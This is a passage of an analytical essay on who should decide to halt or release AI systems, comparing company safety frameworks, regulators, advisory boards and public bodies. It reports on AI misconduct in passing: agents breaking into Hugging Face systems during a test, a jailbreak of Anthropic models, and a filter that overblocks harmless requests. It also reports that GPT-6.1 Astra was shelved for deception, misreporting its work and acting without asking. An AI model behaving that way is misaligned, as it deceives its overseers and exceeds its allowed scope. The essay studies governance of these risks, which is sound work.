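|---|---|---|
| Measure | Critically ill patients ranked lower than a senior nurse ranks them without seeing the system's answer | Which mistakes matter, and to whom |
| Level | Five among the first 200 critically ill patients | Whether a missed fault is worse than a false alarm |
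| Checker | A nurse from another hospital, whom the developer doesn't pay | Whose judgement they will trust |
| Trigger | Any doctor on duty can pause the system; only the board can end the trial | How easy a stop should be |
| Restart | Engineers find the cause, the repaired system passes a new trial, and a patients' panel agrees | How much proof they need, and who bears the cost of waiting |

Even a technical rule reflects preferences, because someone has to choose the level. Suppose a sound system misranks 1% of critically ill patients and a faulty one misranks 5%. Among 200 such patients, a sound system would misrank 2 on average and a faulty one 10, but the actual count will vary by chance.

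| Stop when the count reaches | Chance of stopping a sound system | Chance of missing a faulty one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 6% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 12% |

If the system has a 20% chance of a fault and is fully released whenever it passes the trial, patients and the hospital do best with a limit of five misranked patients, and the developer does best with six. They could probably settle a difference that small before the trial, but after the fifth patient is misranked, the developer will want the higher limit even more.

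If any doctor can stop the system, some will stop it needlessly, as happens with vetoes on a release. But a needless pause for one night does little harm when nurses can take over. Restarting a faulty system is much more dangerous, so a restart should take several people.

After the June order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. A US government testing centre examined it, and the models returned on 1 July. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Nobody seems to have asked the programmers affected how many blocked requests they would accept.

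For future cases, Anthropic and several partners propose scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The parties would still have to agree on who assigns the scores and the score at which a model goes offline.

People also disagree about how firm such conditions can be while knowledge of AI risk is so limited. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends companies' early "if-then commitments", which are promises to take certain precautions if a model shows certain abilities. Karnofsky would rather companies publish imperfect commitments and revise them often than wait decades for mature methods. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues,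 2025) replies in effect that companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide what is safe enough, and that a response plan has to include refusing a release.

Karnofsky is right that a bad first draft can teach people something. But if a company can loosen a limit on the day its model exceeds it, the limit won't stop anything. The hospital could revise its rules freely between trials, but require the patients' panel to agree before anyone loosens them during a trial.

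### When review fails

Even a well-written stopping condition can become too damaging to apply once people depend on the system. After three years with the triage system, the hospital may have cut nursing posts and hired people who have never sorted a queue themselves. Halting would then no longer return the hospital to zero points. If it would lose 500 points by switching the system off but only 450 by keeping it in use, it would keep a system it knew to be faulty. The hospital could limit this dependence by running one shift a week without the system.

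The purchase price is a sunk cost, so it shouldn't affect whether the hospital keeps the system. But a manager who approved the purchase may find it easier to order another review than to admit a mistake, which is a good reason to give the review to someone else.

Some harms appear late, or nobody reports them. A patient who waits too long may go home and die there, and the hospital's records will show only that she left. If staff record just one in five misranked patients, a faulty system that misranks an average of 10 in 200 will average only 2 recorded cases, the same as a sound system with perfect records. To find such harms, the hospital could contact a random sample of patients a month later, including those who left before seeing a doctor.

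A pause can fail too if nobody has said what would end it. It may become a permanent halt that no one chose, or end when public attention moves on. A pause is also worth little unless someone uses the time to learn. Halting for the first period is worth 80 to the developer if engineers use it to find out whether the system is faulty, but only 40 if they learn nothing and the developer faces the same uncertain choice one period later.

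### How Robodebt ended

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a simple automated system, without machine learning, that calculated debts for people who had received welfare payments. From 2015, the government took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone was unemployed for 13 fortnights, correctly reported no income, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Their average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden income while on benefits. People in this position had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

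Review repeatedly failed to stop the use of averaging. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, found in several cases that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher body in public, but the government didn't appeal and kept using the method on other people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the same year, but mainly recommended fairer procedures and clearer communication. The government had also counted on more than a billion dollars of savings, so stopping would have left its budget short.

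People with debts forced the withdrawal through the courts, with help from Victoria Legal Aid. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule on the method. Deanna Amato then sued as well. In November 2019 the government announced it would stop relying on averaging alone, and days later it conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million.

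## Who makes the decision today

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them, judge whether the results are good enough and release them, largely under rules the companies wrote themselves. Similarly, the officials who ran Robodebt decided whether it should continue, until people given debts under the scheme took them to court.

### From test results to release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, a decision goes through four steps:

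1. Evaluators test whether the model has reached a High or Critical level of ability in areas such as cyberattacks. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends safeguards.
3. OpenAI's top management approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. A committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees the decision.

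According to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, management can also decide without the advisory group, and the board can reverse management's decisions. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the board committee would become independent, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as its chair.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes some of the changes. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before its public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system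 is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also writes that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. "May" could be loose wording, but it leaves unclear whether the review is required.

Anthropic's rules of May 2025 gave the final decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Before a release, they had to send their decision and the safety reports behind it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, is closer to an outside participant than anything in OpenAI's procedure, but the rules did not require its agreement to a release.

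### What twelve companies put in writing

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, wrote the *Evaluating* report to find out what companies' safety frameworks commit them to. It covers 12 companies that published a framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

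One criterion is whether the company consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators, about how much risk is acceptable:

| Company | Overall score | Consultation on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% |
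| Magic | 11% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% |

Even Google DeepMind's 10% is generous, since the company earned it by mentioning research and information from industry forums, rather than input from the public or a regulator. The companies did much better on having a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Almost none of them has committed in writing to asking anyone else how much risk to take, though most have written down how they decide.

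The overall scores barely reflect the consultation criterion, which makes up about 0.9% of the total under SaferAI's weights (0.25 × 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.50). A score of 100% on it would have raised Anthropic's overall score from 34% to about 35%.

A company that scored zero may still consult the public, because the researchers scored only the frameworks. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) points to Anthropic's "collective constitution" project and the forums that Meta started with Stanford. But these asked people how an AI system should behave, not how likely a disaster may be before the company has to stop. SaferAI also discloses a small conflict of interest, since it helped to write the framework of G42, the company in third place.

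### Astra released, its successor shelved

OpenAI publicly applied its procedure twice in 2026 and reached opposite decisions within a month. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, a new model in development, was not involved. But on 6 August OpenAI concluded from its own tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's cyber abilities. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it was pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

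OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser, and it built an attack that could take over a computer when someone opened a web file.

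OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

These results show that Astra was better behaved than Sol, but not that it was safe enough. If each attempt to trick it had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Other safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, might catch that person, so the real chance of harm is lower. But OpenAI published no numerical target for its safeguards as a whole, and it rarely does. No company in SaferAI's study scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against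 misuse. Somebody at OpenAI therefore had to judge that 91.5%, together with the other safeguards, was enough.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with some constraints on access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber features for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

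The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI shelved it because of how it behaved in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story of 28 September carried by CNA. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

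OpenAI has named nobody who cast a deciding vote in either case. Under its framework, the decision was management's to make, and the board committee could overrule it. In August the company had said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra, so outsiders could contribute evidence. Nothing in its announcements suggests that any of these outsiders could have stopped Astra's release, or that users who wanted GPT-6.1 could have argued for it.

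The second decision is evidence that a company doesn't always release what it has built. OpenAI gave up a launch just before its developer conference because of its own staff's results. But outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6.1 came to meeting the standard for release, or whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard if a rival had released a better model that week.

### Promises a company can change

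Anthropic's policy used to include a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 the company adopted a third version, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company may seldom have such a lead.

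The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may reduce the total risk very little while a less careful rival takes the lead. This is reasonable for one company, but if every developer adopts the argument, none will stop first. Even before the change, Anthropic's policy let it consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor had similar abilities without similar protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Google DeepMind and Meta also measure some risks against what other models can already do.

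A company that has dropped its promise to pause can still pause, as Anthropic did in November when it postponed the training of its next model to January. Without the promise, though, nobody could have held the company to a pause it didn't want.

Anthropic at least published detailed reasons for its change. SaferAI found that other companies had weakened their frameworks without explaining why. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on what its models could do. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those limits on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI may have decided that the limits were badly chosen, but readers can't tell whether it removed them for that reason or because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

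In September 2026, Amodei and Altman pledged to have outside evaluators work inside their companies, which was meant to make this kind of thing easier to see. The review of OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research shows the value and limits of such access, since they found weaknesses but had to rely on the company's account of the fixes.

An embedded evaluator can warn the public only if the company lets her publish. SaferAI scored the frameworks before the pledges, and all twelve companies got 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. That promise would be worth more than letting evaluators work inside the company. Neither company has offered evaluators the stronger power to block a release.

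### When an advisory board said no

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018. In its first report, in June 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras. The board considered the technology too unreliable and was particularly concerned that it worked less well for some ethnic groups than others. Axon agreed not to sell the feature "at this time".

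Three years later the board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use when they might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8 to 4 against the trial. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. About a week later Axon announced a much larger plan than the one the board had just rejected. It would develop Taser drones, combined with surveillance cameras, to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

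The vote had not stopped Axon, but the publicity around the resignations apparently did. Resigning in protest has drawbacks, because it works only once and leaves the company free to choose new advisers. Axon later set up a new advisory council.

Axon's answer on face recognition was also temporary. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of several thousand people. Axon called this early field research, not a product launch. The technology had improved since 2019, so testing it again was not necessarily wrong. But the board had objected to its accuracy and fairness, and Axon had not agreed with anyone outside the company on how accurate the cameras had to be or who would check, so it could decide alone when "at this time" no longer applied.

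### How much power has passed to the public

The Democracy Levels framework, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, grades how far an organisation has handed a decision about AI to a democratic process. Its levels run from minimal consultation to substantive collective control, in the summary by Bachmann and colleagues. They add that control depends on who takes part, which decisions are open to them, and how their answers affect the result. The cases so far fall roughly in this order, with the least public control first:

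| Case | What people outside could do | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra | Chosen organisations could test Astra | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's policy of February 2026 | Read the published reasons | Anthropic |
| Axon's drones | Appointed experts voted against a trial | Axon |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 members of the public answered the companies' questions | Six companies |
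| Snohomish County assembly | Residents chosen by lot wrote proposals, and the council had agreed to respond | The county council |
| South Korea's reactors | 471 citizens chose between finishing and stopping | The government, which followed them |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions rank lowest, below even minimal consultation. Axon's board is harder to place because it had more influence than most consultations but represented nobody except its members. If Axon had promised to obey the board, power would have passed from the company to a dozen experts the company had picked. That would have been a check on the company but would have done little to make the decision more democratic.

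The forum and the county assembly clearly rank higher because ordinary people took part, although neither could order a halt. Only the Korean citizens came close to collective control, and even in their case the government chose the question and could in principle have ignored their answer.

A higher level is not always better, and few people would want citizens to vote on every software update. The case for public control is strongest where a decision could seriously harm people who never agreed to it. OpenAI seems to accept that case for at least one decision, whether to proceed with AI systems that improve themselves without human help. It said this must depend on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In the passages quoted there, OpenAI doesn't explain who would make these choices or what it would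 do if the answer were no.

### What the law adds

In the European Union, a public body can now overrule a developer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

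The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so the developer still makes the first decision. This matters most when the developer publishes a model's weights, because no order can recall them. People affected by a model have no vote in the decision, though they may trust a regulator that answers to elected governments more than they trust the developer.

A large enough fine can bring a developer's interests closer to other people's. In the hospital example, an extra penalty of 800 for releasing a faulty system would make the developer as cautious as the patients. If the regulator caught only half of all faulty releases, the penalty would have to be 1600, or sixteen times what the developer earns from releasing a sound system. A regulator that rarely caught faulty releases would need fines that few laws allow.

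California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. The *Evaluating* report notes that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since "we may pause" is much harder to violate than "we will pause". OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, but it still bases its decisions on its separate Preparedness Framework.

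Illinois has an audit law, but how much an audit adds depends on what the auditor has to assess. Anthropic's rules of May 2025 already provided for an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed the right reports about a model without having to consider whether the model was too dangerous to release. An auditor who did consider this could still only report the problem, unless the law required a halt after a bad result.

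Governments can also act without such a procedure, as the US did with its June order to Anthropic. Acting this way was fast, but it left developers unable to predict what would trigger the next order.

### Should developers keep the decision?

Speed is the best argument for leaving some decisions with developers, because no regulator or assembly could react as quickly. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's staff are expected to pause suspicious activity by a model if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company has built a "control room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so that it can act faster in incidents like the one behind its 11-day training pause in September.

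Developers also have the expertise and confidential information needed for the decision. Only specialists can judge whether Astra's attack on a browser would work outside the laboratory. OpenAI was still reporting the two new flaws Astra had found to the software's maintainers, so publishing all the evidence for a public debate could have helped attackers.

Neither point shows that the developer has to make the final decision. Drug companies also know their products best and have trade secrets, but Newman and colleagues point out that in medicine and food the law doesn't let manufacturers be the only judges of safety. A regulator can also hire specialists and keep secrets, although it may struggle to match developers' salaries.

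The main argument against letting developers decide is that they gain from a release while other people bear much of the harm. In the hospital example, even an honest developer that estimates the risk perfectly releases the system in many cases where patients would want it constrained. The developer also chooses which tests to run and when it has tested enough. Newman and colleagues object that Google alone decides where its threshold lies, whether a model has crossed it and what to do then. They would not count industry groups as independent overseers, because the leading developers provide nearly all of the groups' money.

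Rose suggests that the public should set values and priorities and experts should work out how to apply them. He used to work on public consultation at Meta, so he has reason to favour it, but this division makes sense for many questions. It is less clear how it would apply to Astra, because Rose leaves matters such as national security to experts, and a model that can break into well-protected systems is plainly a national security matter. The public could still set the acceptable chance of a major attack, and experts could estimate whether a model stays below it.

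Halting and releasing a model can also have different decision-makers. A developer could keep the power to halt a model on its own at any hour, but need an outsider's agreement to release one. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues used for the unilateralist's curse, a developer deciding alone wrongly releases a harmful system 15.9% of the time. If an equally fallible outsider also has to agree, this falls to 0.159², or about 2.5%. However, requiring both to agree would block 29% of good releases instead of 16%.

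As before, the figures apply only if mistakes are independent. An evaluator who relies on the company's tests, data and definition of harm will tend to repeat the company's mistakes, so their approval adds very little safety.
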